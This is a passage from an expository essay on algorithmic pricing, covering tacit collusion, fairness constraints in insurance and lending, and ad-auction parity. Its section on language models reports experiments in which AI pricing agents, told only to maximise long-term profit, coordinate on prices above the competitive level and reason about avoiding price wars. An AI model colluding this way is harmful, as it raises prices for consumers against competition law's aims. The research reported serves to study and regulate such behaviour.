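where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of both products, and a₀ is the appeal of buying neither. The number μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When it is small, a slightly lower price wins over nearly everyone.

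Calvano and colleagues set a at 2, μ at 0.25 and a₀ at 0, and each unit costs its seller 1. The competitive price is then about 1.47. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

The algorithms usually settled on prices between these two. Depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented, they earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit available from charging the monopoly price. Learning was slow, taking an average of 850,000 periods in one typical setting.

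To check whether prices were high simply because the algorithms had not learned that undercutting was profitable, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm cut its own price to roughly 1.54 in the next period, whether the first cut had been large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. This short price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

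The threat of punishment seems to have kept prices up. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, so that neither could punish the other, prices stayed close to the competitive level. Making the algorithms put much less weight on future profit had a similar effect. Adding sellers weakened coordination less. The algorithms captured 85 per cent of the extra profit with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

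### One seller keeps to the competitive price

A constrained seller would keep its price low indefinitely, not just for a few periods. The table uses the same demand formula to show profits per potential buyer in each period when the seller's rule binds it to the competitive price.

| Situation | Constrained seller's price | Rival's price | Buyers won by constrained seller | Buyers won by rival | Constrained seller's profit | Rival's profit |
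|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule not yet in force, both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 37% | 37% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Rule in force, rival's price stays high | 1.47 | 1.92 | 78% | 13% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Rule in force, rival follows | 1.47 | 1.47 | 47% | 47% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the constrained seller wins more than twice as many buyers as before but earns only slightly more, because it makes 0.47 on each sale instead of 0.92. The rival loses about two thirds of its profit. Its most profitable response to a price of 1.47 is to charge about 1.47 too. Once it matches that price, each seller serves more buyers than under coordination, because the lower price attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

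In this example, the constrained seller never earns less than its rival. If both reinvest their profits, the rival can't outgrow it, so competition between the two doesn't eliminate the constrained design.

Its owner may still want to drop the rule. Compared with coordination, the owner gains 0.03 in each period when the rival's price stays high and loses 0.12 in each period after the rival lowers its price too. The owner therefore needs about four periods of gains to offset one period of losses. If dropping the rule restored the high prices, the owner's profit would rise by half.

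The temptation depends on how much the owner cares about future profit. In the simplest theory, a single price cut ends coordination for good. A seller then prefers to keep coordinating if it values next period's profit, relative to this period's, at more than

(D − C) ÷ (D − N)

where C is its profit under coordination, N is its profit under competition and D is what it earns by undercutting for one period. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this condition in their model. Against a rival at 1.92, the most profitable undercut is a price of about 1.66, which earns 0.41. The threshold is therefore (0.410 − 0.337) ÷ (0.410 − 0.223), or about 0.39. A shop that reprices every day would have to value tomorrow's profit at less than two fifths of today's before it preferred to undercut.

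Fixed costs could also put the constrained seller at risk. If each seller pays 0.25 per potential buyer in rent and wages, both profit when they coordinate but lose money at the competitive price. The constrained seller's refusal to coordinate then threatens both businesses, and the one with larger reserves lasts longer.

### Petrol stations with and without the software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

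In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors reported that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only for stations with a local competitor. This makes it unlikely that the software was merely better at finding profitable prices, since that should have helped stations without competitors too. The most useful comparison is between markets with exactly two stations:

| Stations using the software | Change in the market's average margin |
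|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | 28% higher |

One station without the software was enough to keep the pair's average margin unchanged. If that margin was 10 cents a litre, the pair missed out on a rise to 12.8 cents. This resembles the worked example, in which one seller's refusal keeps both at the competitive price.

The market average doesn't show what happened to the station without the software. It could have won customers from its neighbour or lost them, and its margin could have moved in the opposite direction to its neighbour's. The station was also not necessarily constrained, since its manager may have been slow to buy the software and was still free to match a neighbour's high price by hand.

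### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Pricing software can raise prices even when it does not punish rivals for undercutting. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart, between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one did so once a day, and two did so once a week, early on Sundays. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest retailers changed their prices for the same product 13 and 34 per cent more often than usual.

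Retailers that changed prices less often charged more for identical products. The second fastest charged about 7 per cent more than the fastest, the one that changed prices daily charged about 10 per cent more, and those that changed them weekly charged 28 and 33 per cent more.

Brown and MacKay explain the pattern with a model in which the slow seller knows that the fast one will undercut any price it sets. Cutting its price would win the slow seller few customers, so it charges more, and the fast seller can then raise its price too. The following figures come from applying this reasoning to the demand formula above, with one seller setting its price first and the other responding.

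| | Slow seller | Fast seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Share of potential buyers | 37% | 54% |
| Profit | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Both firms earn more than the 0.22 they would earn if they set prices simultaneously, although neither punishes the other or holds back to encourage future cooperation. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the market for allergy drugs and estimated that differences in pricing speed raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent.

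As in trading, a ban on agreements would not remove this extra profit. A firm that forbids its own algorithm to react to rivals' prices becomes the slow seller. It earns more than under ordinary competition, but it loses customers to a faster rival that earns even more. A firm that instead fixes its price at the competitive level gains market share, so two firms that both promise not to coordinate could fare very differently depending on which rule they adopt.

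The slow retailers in the study stayed in business throughout the 18 months, despite their higher prices. Four of the five had many physical shops and all sold many products besides allergy medicine, so their survival may have had little to do with their pricing software. In the model, if one retailer already reprices quickly, a second earns more by staying slower than by matching its speed, because equal speed would bring back ordinary competition.

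### Landlords who set their own rents

The best evidence on how sellers without the software fared comes from housing. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data, with about a third of the apartments, used it.

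During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software cut their rents and had fewer empty apartments than landlords of similar buildings who set rents themselves. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, the software's users charged more and had more empty apartments. These comparisons don't show which group made more money overall.

The pattern in the recession suggests that the software helped landlords respond to demand, since coordination would have kept rents up. Either explanation fits the recovery, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies, which faster responses to demand alone wouldn't explain. The spread of a competing program had no significant effect on their rents or vacancies.

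Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated how renters choose between apartments, and tested whether each landlord using the software maximises its own profit or users of the same program maximise their joint profit. Joint profit maximisation fitted the data better, which implies that coordination added an average of $25 to the monthly rent. The software covered about 4.2 million apartments nationally. The test can't show how the coordination came about or whether it was legal.

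When rents rise, some tenants move elsewhere. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79 per cent of households leaving a building in their data would move to rented housing not covered by the data, such as smaller buildings, which are less likely to use the software. Landlords who don't coordinate thus gain tenants from those who do, just as the constrained seller gains buyers in the worked example.

They can't gain as many, however, because apartment buildings fill up. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, that a nearly full building is a poor substitute for its neighbour because it has few empty apartments for people leaving the neighbour. This weakens competition even without coordination, so coordination adds little to rents, which might explain why the estimate is only $25. It also limits the market share that an honest landlord can win by charging less.

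Some of the increase may not come from coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooling information may change the rents landlords set even if each is competing. A landlord that refuses to share data could therefore lose some useful forecasting as well as the coordination. The settlement with RealPage, whose software is the main one in these studies, restricts the use of competitors' data, so it could reduce both.

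### Language models as price setters

Q-learning takes so long to train that critics doubted whether firms would use it for pricing. Language models don't have this problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of language models to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting how. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In a 2026 revision, the researchers report the same result with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

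Small changes to the instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. Models given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To find out whether this reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more.

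A firm could therefore weaken or strengthen coordination by accident. For example, an owner who has never thought about competitors may write an instruction that makes the firm's agent reluctant to undercut them.

Keppo and colleagues studied what happens when the two sellers differ. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. They also used the same demand formula as Calvano and colleagues, but hid it from the models. They told patient sellers to value future profit highly and short-sighted sellers to maximise only the current period's profit. The table gives averages over ten runs.

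| Sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient models, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |

The third row comes close to a unilateral constraint. A seller that cares only about current profit has no reason to keep its price high in return for its rival doing the same. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged an average of 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. By the demand formula, the short-sighted seller attracted 50 per cent of potential buyers and earned 0.30 per period, while the patient one attracted 40 per cent and earned 0.26. The short-sighted seller earned more than its rival, but it would have earned 0.33 if both sellers had been patient and charged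 1.80.

In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, a seller that was kept from seeing its rival's prices earned less than the rival. It always charged 1.60, and the informed seller responded by settling at 1.55. The informed seller attracted about 50 per cent of buyers to the other's 41 per cent, and earned 0.28 to the other's 0.25. Among the retailers, too, the seller that couldn't react charged more and sold less. If only one firm gives up competitors' data, it may therefore lose customers to a firm that keeps using it, even though both earn more than they would at the competitive price.

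Undercutting is also more attractive when a rival cannot monitor prices well. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a seller that cuts its price is punished only if the rival detects the cut. With the figures from the worked example, a seller prefers to coordinate if it values next period's profit at more than about 39 per cent of this period's. If the rival detects only one cut in ten, that threshold rises to about 86 per cent.

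Other differences between sellers had less predictable effects. A language model and a Q-learning algorithm never reached a stable high price, because the language model's attempts to keep its price steady didn't affect the Q-learning algorithm's behaviour. A large and a small version of the same language model reached almost the same price as two large ones, with the small version following the large one. Three patient models charged even higher prices than two did, but five failed to coordinate within 1,000 periods.

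### Telling a model not to collude

An owner can write an ethical constraint for a language model in one sentence. Keppo and colleagues told sellers run by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to avoid collusion, without explaining how. With two patient sellers, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1.

A price of 2.31 is well above what a monopolist would charge, and by the demand formula each seller earned only 0.24 from it, hardly more than the competitive profit of 0.22. At 1.04, each earned about 0.02, so the instruction cost the sellers nine tenths of the profit they could have made by competing normally.

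Both sellers in these experiments received the instruction, so the constraint was universal. The demand formula suggests what would happen if only one did. If the constrained seller charged 1.04 whatever its rival did, the rival's most profitable price would be about 1.33.

| | Constrained seller | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Share of potential buyers | 74% | 24% |
| Profit | 0.03 | 0.08 |

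The constrained seller still has the larger market share, but now the rival earns more than twice as much. If both reinvest, or if each has fixed costs of 0.05, the constrained seller is the one in danger. Competition law does not require prices this low, so the danger comes from how the model interprets its instruction.

An owner might try to avoid this danger by telling the agent to earn as much as it can in the current period, as a seller that isn't coordinating would. Under that instruction, two DeepSeek-R1 sellers settled at the competitive price of 1.47, but two GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05, which is almost at cost. An owner would therefore need to test the instruction on the model that will set the prices.

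## Fair prices, insurance and credit

A seller can win customers from its rivals by refusing to coordinate on price. It can also win them by charging everyone the same price, but it loses money if the customers it attracts cost more to serve. This problem, called adverse selection, is the clearest way a fair algorithm can fail in a competitive market.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it £50 a year in claims and the other half cost £150. If the insurer must charge everyone the same price, it can cover its costs by charging £100. If a rival then offers the two groups prices of £55 and £155, the lower-cost customers leave, and the first insurer loses £50 a year on each customer who stays.

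In practice, customers leave gradually, in a process economists call a *death spiral*. If the insurer starts with 100 customers and half of the cheaper ones leave, the average cost of the remaining 75 is about £117. Raising the price to £117 gives the other cheaper customers a stronger reason to leave, and once they have gone, the insurer must charge each remaining customer £150 to break even.

The insurer may survive by charging £150, which covers its costs and undercuts the rival's price for the costlier group. It still obeys its rule of charging everyone the same. But the customers who cost less to insure no longer share the cost of insuring the others, who pay almost as much as the rival would charge them.

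If a law binds every insurer to one price, a price of £100 is stable as long as everybody keeps buying. An insurer that charged £95 would attract both groups and lose £5 on the average customer. However, if the group that costs less to insure thinks insurance is worth only £90, its members will not buy it, and every insurer will end up charging £150.

### Blue Cross and its single price

The American health insurer Blue Cross kept to a single price while its rivals priced by risk. It grew out of a 1929 scheme in which a group of Dallas teachers paid a hospital a fixed $6 for 21 days of care. A separate organisation, Blue Shield, later covered doctors' fees. Both used *community rating*, charging healthy and sick people the same premium. Thomasson's *Health Insurance in the United States* explains that their non-profit status required this. That status also exempted them from tax and from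 the reserve requirements that ordinary insurers had to meet.

Commercial insurers had avoided health insurance because they feared adverse selection. Blue Cross and Blue Shield, known as the Blues, showed how to limit it by insuring groups of employed workers, who are fairly healthy and get insurance through their jobs rather than seeking it because they are ill. Commercial insurers then entered the market in the 1940s, using *experience rating*, which bases the premium on past claims, so they could offer healthy groups a lower price. By 1951, commercial insurers covered 41.5 million people for hospital care, while the Blues covered 40.9 million.

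The Blues were losing market share but not shrinking, because the whole industry had covered fewer than 21 million people in 1940 and both kinds of insurer had room to grow. Still, some of the Blues' largest groups left for commercial policies, and the Blues responded by relaxing their constraint. Thomasson (2002), in *Did Blue Cross and Blue Shield Suffer from Adverse Selection?*, reports that by 1959 only 28 per cent of Blue Cross plans relied on community rating alone. The others used experience rating for at least some large customers.

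To find out whether the Blues had attracted costlier customers, Thomasson used a survey of American families' medical spending in 1957.

| How the family was insured | Average medical spending in the year | Average monthly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Blues, through a group | $496 | $7.03 |
| Commercial insurer, through a group | $459 | $6.27 |
| Blues, individually | $558 | $7.38 |
| Commercial insurer, individually | $356 | $7.62 |

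In the individual market, where the Blues still used community rating, their customers spent 57 per cent more on medical care than the commercial insurers' customers but paid slightly lower premiums. Among families insured through a group, the Blues' customers differed little from the commercial insurers' customers, and Thomasson thinks experience rating helped the Blues there.

The single price was probably not the only cause. Commercial insurers often required individual applicants to have a medical examination, while the Blues asked only for a health statement. The law also required the Blues to offer individual policies to people leaving a group, and these families had the highest spending, at $655. The Blues' individual policies were also somewhat more generous, which may have encouraged people to use more care. When Thomasson tried to separate hidden differences in health from the effect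 of being insured, the results pointed to adverse selection but were not statistically significant.

The Blues survived much longer than their original rule did. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, later found that both the Blues and commercial insurers used experience rating for large groups, and that the Blues' pricing for individuals had come to resemble commercial practice. In 1986, after a GAO report found little difference between the Blues and commercial insurers, the Blues lost part of their federal tax exemption. Their history suggests that a subsidy can help a constrained seller compete without ensuring that it keeps the constraint.

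### When every insurer must obey

New York required community rating from 1993. Buchmueller and DiNardo (1999), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, compared the state with Pennsylvania, which had no such reform, and Connecticut, which had a milder one. They found no evidence of a death spiral, since the share of people in small groups who had health insurance did not fall in New York relative to either state.

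Many New Yorkers switched to insurance from health maintenance organisations, which usually restrict members to certain doctors and hospitals. Healthy people may mind such restrictions less, because they expect to need less care. Insurers that can't charge healthy and less healthy people different prices can therefore still separate them by offering different products. In the worked example, an insurer might design a basic policy for £60 that appeals only to the group that is cheaper to insure. An algorithm that must quote everyone the same price could learn to do this if its owner lets it choose the terms of the policy.

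The results were worse in a market where customers could easily go without insurance. Many older Americans buy private insurance to pay costs that Medicare, the public scheme, doesn't cover. Curto (2022) compared people living within 25 miles of a border between areas with different pricing rules. Where states required insurers to use community rating and accept every applicant, substantial adverse selection followed. When every insurer must follow the same rules, rivals can't offer healthy customers a lower price, but those customers can still decide that the insurance isn't worth buying.

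In 2012, all European insurers became subject to the same pricing constraint. EU law had allowed countries to permit different premiums for men and women if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, according to *CJEU* (2011), a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The European Court of Justice struck down this provision in March 2011. The factsheet *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing in insurance* explains that from 21 December 2012, insurers had to charge men and women the same price for the same product in all new contracts, including car insurance, life insurance and annuities.

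British men paid 14 per cent more than women for car insurance before the change but only 2 per cent more a month later, according to quotes for more than 20,000 drivers examined by Uswitch (2013), a price comparison service. Women's average premium rose by 8 per cent and men's fell by 6 per cent. For women aged 17 and 18, premiums rose by half.

Newcastle University (2016) pointed out that insurers could have obeyed the court by lowering men's prices instead of raising women's. But an insurer that charges everyone the lower price will lose money if that price doesn't cover the average cost. Insurers may even have raised prices overall. Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* quotes a German newspaper headline from January 2013, "More expensive for all".

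The ban prevented insurers from competing for women by openly charging them less, but they could still use information related to sex. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, distinguish two reasons why men and women may still pay different premiums. The two groups may differ in a characteristic that affects risk, such as how far they drive, or an insurer may put extra weight on a characteristic because it helps predict a customer's sex. If men tend to buy more powerful cars, for example, an algorithm that isn't given a driver's sex may learn to charge more for those cars than their own risk justifies. An insurer that limits such substitutes more strictly than the law requires again accepts a constraint that its competitors don't face, and may lose customers who cost less to insure to those competitors.

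A rule can also bind all firms of one type but not their competitors of another type. In Germany, the ban on gender-based pricing changed prices in private health insurance but not in the public system, which competes with it for some customers. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (Huang and Salm, 2018) found that women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance. Women have higher health costs on average, so the private insurers' mix of customers became more expensive and the public insurers' mix became cheaper. The ban had no such effect on civil servants, whose employers' subsidies had always made private insurance the better deal for them. Huang and Salm see the overall result as an improvement, because private insurers had previously attracted a disproportionate share of low-cost customers. For private insurers, however,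 the change was a cost, even though their private rivals faced it too.

### Customers who differ in what they will pay

When groups differ only in how much they are willing to pay, a seller that must charge everyone the same price gives up some profit but doesn't have to sell to anyone at a loss. How much profit it gives up depends on how much competition it faces.

A monopolist can lose a lot if it must limit the gap between its highest and lowest prices. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies such a limit for a monopolist that knows the most each customer would pay. The table applies the paper's equations to customers whose maximum prices are spread evenly from £0 to £100, for a product that costs nothing to supply. The figures are averages per potential customer.

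| Largest gap allowed | Prices charged | Seller's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | £0 to £100 | £50 | £0 | £50 |
| £20 | £40 to £60 | £34 | £8 | £42 |
| £0 | £50 | £25 | £12.50 | £37.50 |

With no limit on how it sets prices, the monopolist charges each customer the most they will pay and takes the whole benefit. Charging everyone a single price of £50 halves its profit. Customers gain overall, but the combined benefit to customers and the monopolist falls because those who would pay less than £50 no longer buy. Although the monopolist earns less, it has no unconstrained rival that could outgrow it.

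*Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* points out that customer data lets a monopolist charge more, but competing firms can use the same data to aim offers at people who might switch, which makes competition fiercer. A rule that forbids such offers may therefore raise prices.

That depends partly on which customers matter more to the seller. Suppose a shop has no rival in one town and earns £12 on each sale there. In a second town, where it has 100 customers, it faces competition and earns only £3 on each sale. A new rule requires it to charge the same price in both towns.

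If the first town has 20 customers, the shop earns £360 by charging the lower price everywhere and £240 by charging the higher one and losing the second town. It chooses the lower price, so the rule spreads the effect of competition to the first town, where customers save £9 each. If the first town has 50 customers, the shop earns £450 at the lower price and £600 at the higher one. The rule therefore leads it to abandon the second town, which weakens competition there, and its rival can raise prices.

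### When two firms share a fairness rule

*Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* models the *loyalty penalty*, the practice of charging loyal customers more while offering low prices to attract new ones. Two firms compete in two markets, and each has the loyal customers in one of them. A regulator limits the gap between a firm's prices in the two markets.

The limit can ease a price war when competition is intense, leaving some people better off and nobody worse off. But where competition is weak, it can strengthen each firm's hold over its loyal customers and lead to prices as high as a cartel's.

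A simpler example shows how the second result can happen. Shops A and B each have 100 loyal customers, who would pay up to £12 above cost at their own shop but only £5 above cost at the other.

| Which shops must charge everyone the same | A's margin | B's margin | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £7 | £7 | £700 | £700 |
| Only A, and B can respond to A's price | £7 | £12 | £700 | £1,200 |
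| Both | £12 | £12 | £1,200 | £1,200 |

With no rule, each shop offers to supply the other's customers at cost. A customer would gain £5 by accepting, so the customer's own shop can charge no more than £7 above cost.

When the rule binds both shops, A can win B's customers only by charging everybody less than £5 above cost. That would bring in less than £1,000 from 200 customers, so A prefers to earn £1,200 from its own. B does the same, and customers end up paying £5 more than before. The high price lasts only if customers are strongly loyal. If they would pay up to £9 above cost at the other shop, A could earn nearly £1,800 by undercutting B.

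In the middle row, the rule binds only A. A earns £700, the same as it would without the rule. But A can no longer tempt B's customers with a special offer, so B raises its price and earns £500 more than A. If both shops reinvest, B outgrows A even though A's profit hasn't fallen. An honest firm in this position would benefit commercially from a law that binds its rival too, so its customers have reason to be suspicious if it asks for one.

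### Taxing unfair outcomes

A regulator can also let firms set different prices but tax them if some groups buy much less than others. Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, simulated this approach in a health insurance market with two insurers and a credit market with five lenders. Each market had high-, middle- and low-income consumers, who differed in how much they cost to serve and how strongly they reacted to prices. Any consumer could refuse every offer.

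The researchers measured fairness as one minus the largest gap between groups in the proportion who bought nothing. If 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another bought nothing, fairness would be 0.8. They compared an untaxed market with two taxes on profit. One was a simple tax that fell steadily as a firm's sales became more equal across the groups. The other used reinforcement learning to adjust the tax rates, with a reward based on the firms' average profit after tax multiplied by fairness.

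The table expresses profit after tax as a percentage of what a cartel would earn.

| Market and tax | Profit after tax | Fairness | Consumers who bought nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, no tax | 70% | 0.82 | 13.7% |
| Insurance, simple tax | 64% | 0.90 | 12.0% |
| Insurance, learned tax | 71% | 0.90 | 12.1% |
| Credit, no tax | 63% | 0.66 | 17.3% |
| Credit, simple tax | 55% | 0.71 | 15.9% |
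| Credit, learned tax | 62% | 0.77 | 21.8% |

In insurance, the learned tax made the market fairer and slightly raised profits, and fewer people went without cover. Thibodeau and colleagues suggest that the tax implicitly coordinated the firms, which had been competing away some of their joint profit. The price-gap rule eases a price war in a similar way.

In credit, the learned tax improved fairness at almost no cost to lenders, but more people went without loans overall. Fewer low-income consumers went without, but more middle- and high-income consumers did. A measure based only on the gap between groups can improve because the better-served group is losing out. Both simulated markets were fairer under a cartel than under free competition, although the cartel's prices drove away about a third of insurance customers and two fifths of borrowers.

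The reward used to learn the tax also left out what consumers saved, so it gave little incentive to keep prices low. The simulation still suggests that a universal constraint need not ruin the firms that obey it, but it can't show what would happen to one fair insurer among untaxed rivals. In an earlier simulation, described in *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2024), a firm that chose to weigh fairness in its pricing often gave up very little profit, but it had no rivals competing for the same customers.

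### Fair lenders and unfair lending

Even if every lender in a market uses a fair algorithm, creditworthy borrowers from different groups may still have unequal chances of getting a loan offer. Gradwohl and colleagues, whose example of two fair employers appeared earlier, developed this argument mainly for lenders. They call a lender fair if it accepts the same proportion of creditworthy applicants from each group, and a market fair if creditworthy members of each group are equally likely to get at least one offer.

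The two can come apart when lenders buy the same software. Suppose each lender has plenty of data about one group and builds its own program to assess it, but both rely on an outside supplier's program for the other group. As with the two employers, the lenders then make independent mistakes about the first group but reject the same people from the second. If every program wrongly rejects a proportion β of creditworthy applicants, the gap between the proportions that both lenders reject is

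β − β² = β(1 − β)

or 16 percentage points if β is 20 per cent. More accurate programs narrow the gap.

The gap can also come from differences in where lenders do business. If everyone in one group can apply to both lenders but only half of the other group can, the gap is half as large, at 8 points.

Making one lender fairer can make the whole market less fair. Gradwohl and colleagues describe a lender that accepts every creditworthy applicant from one group but wrongly rejects some from a second. A specialist lender serves only the second group and makes no mistakes, so every creditworthy person can get a loan somewhere. If the first lender equalises its error rates by wrongly rejecting some of the first group too, those applicants cannot get a loan, because the specialist does not serve their group.

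To see how often this might happen, the researchers trained pairs of simple lending programs on data from about 890,000 loans made through Lending Club, an American lending platform, between 2007 and 2015. The data didn't record race or sex, so they compared people with and without mortgages. In three experiments where both programs served the same borrowers, adjusting both for fairness made the market less fair in more than three quarters of runs with 300 training examples, and in 16 to 30 per cent of runs with 100,000.

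These percentages measure how often fairness got worse, not by how much. In one reported run, the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which few borrowers would notice. The experiments also don't measure profit, so they don't show whether the adjusted lenders would lose business.

Whether a fair lender can survive competition probably depends on why other lenders treat groups differently. If one group defaults more often, a lender that must charge both groups the same interest rate faces the same problem as the fair insurer. But if a lender rejects people who would have repaid, a fairer rival can profit by lending to them, as Becker's argument predicts.

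Some unequal treatment seems to be of the second kind. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of American car loans in which Black and Hispanic applicants had approval rates 1.5 percentage points lower than other applicants, even after the researchers controlled for creditworthiness. Gradwohl and colleagues cite research by Bartlett and others (2022) as evidence that algorithmic lending has also led to higher rejection rates and interest rates for minority applicants. If these applicants are as creditworthy as they appear, lenders are missing profitable business, and competition has been slow to correct the mistake.

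### Uniform prices and public exposure

Some large retailers charge uniform prices even though no law requires it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that American retail chains charge nearly the same prices in shops with very different customers, and that this reduces their profits. The chains can still cover their costs, which is enough to survive by Alchian's standard. If most of their competitors do the same, uniform pricing also puts them at little competitive disadvantage.

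Uniform prices at chains are good evidence that a costly limit on pricing can last. They are weaker evidence that a limit adopted for ethical reasons can last, because a chain may keep uniform prices for convenience or because it fears annoying its customers. A chain that uses them only for convenience might drop them once software makes local pricing easy.

Companies can have good reason to fear annoying their customers. Chen and colleagues recount that Amazon once charged some customers over 40 per cent more than others for DVDs, then apologised publicly and refunded 6,896 people. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, ended its price tests after they were publicly exposed in late 2025. In such cases, the harm an unconstrained pricing algorithm does to its owner's reputation can outweigh the extra sales it brings in.

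Exposure works best when people can easily see that they are paying different prices for the same thing. Companies that sell taxi rides, insurance or loans can often say that the product or the risk was different. Chen and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 100 million ride-hailing records from Chicago, which found higher fares in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents and more poverty. A passenger who compares one fare with a friend's can't tell whether the difference comes from the neighbourhood, the traffic or the time of day.

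## Advertising algorithms that must reach groups equally

An employer that wants men and women to see its job advertisement at equal rates has to buy ad space at auction, where other advertisers may have made one group more expensive to reach. Either the employer or the platform has to pay to correct the resulting imbalance.

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so an advertiser's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose a view is worth 20 to the employer. If the best rival bid is 5, the employer pays 5 whether it bids 10 or 20. If the best rival bid is 21, the employer can win only by paying 21 for a view worth 20. In a single auction, the employer therefore can do no better than bid 20.

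An employer that advertises a job to men and women alike may still reach more men than women. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) cites a field experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was designed to be gender-neutral. On Facebook, where 52 per cent of users were women, it reached 20 per cent more men than women. Lambrecht and Tucker explained that advertisers value young women highly, which makes them more expensive to reach, so an algorithm that looks for the cheapest views will show the advertisement mostly to men.

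The employer could run one campaign for men and another for women, but platforms often reject such campaigns for fear of discrimination, according to Celis and colleagues. Equal budgets would also reach equal numbers of men and women only if both groups cost the same to reach. If a woman costs 21 and a man costs 5, spending 105 on each campaign reaches 21 men and 5 women.

### Paying more than a view is worth

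Nasr and Tschantz asked how an advertiser should bid if it alone obeys a parity constraint. As in their earlier example, every view is worth 20 to the employer, rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men, and the permitted difference is one. This time, a woman visits first, followed by two men.

| Employer's strategy | Gain from the woman | Gain from the first man | Gain from the second man | Total gain | Total spent |
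|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, bids 20 | 0 (loses) | 15 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Obeys the rule, bids 20 | 0 (loses) | 15 | 0 (must skip) | 15 | 5 |
| Obeys the rule, bids 22 for the woman | −1 | 15 | 15 | 29 | 31 |

By bidding 22, the employer wins the woman's view at a loss of 1, which allows it to buy the second man's view and gain 15. Overbidding reduces the cost of the constraint from 15 to 1. An employer that knew two men were coming would bid up to 35 for the woman.

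The overbidding employer spends three times as much as the unconstrained one (last column) to earn slightly less. Nasr and Tschantz assume advertisers have unlimited budgets, but a small firm with only 20 to spend could not use this strategy.

A real bidder doesn't know who will visit next, so it has to weigh the possibilities. Nasr and Tschantz proved that its best bid is

value of this view + δ × (expected future profit after winning − expected future profit after losing)

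where δ is the chance that the campaign continues to the next auction. Suppose δ is almost 1. If winning a woman's view would raise expected future profit by 8, the employer should bid about 28. If winning another man's view would use up its allowance and lower future profit by 6, it should bid about 14.

On a 2013 laptop, the program took less than ten minutes to prepare a strategy and two microseconds to calculate each bid. Unlike the compulsory audit in the earlier example, this constraint therefore wouldn't impose a large fixed cost on a small firm.

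### When parity is cheap

Nasr and Tschantz simulated longer campaigns with ten bidders in each auction. They used 18 million bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo searches in 2002 and 2003. Because those records don't show who saw each advertisement, they also generated artificial bids with different prices for men and women.

The rule did little harm to the advertiser when it allowed a large difference between the groups, or when the campaign was too short to reach the limit. It did the most harm when one group was rare, especially if that group was also expensive. When women were the rare group, other advertisers bought most of the few ad views available from them. The constrained advertiser then reached its limit for men and had to sit out auctions it could have won cheaply. Overbidding for women delayed this problem but didn't remove it.

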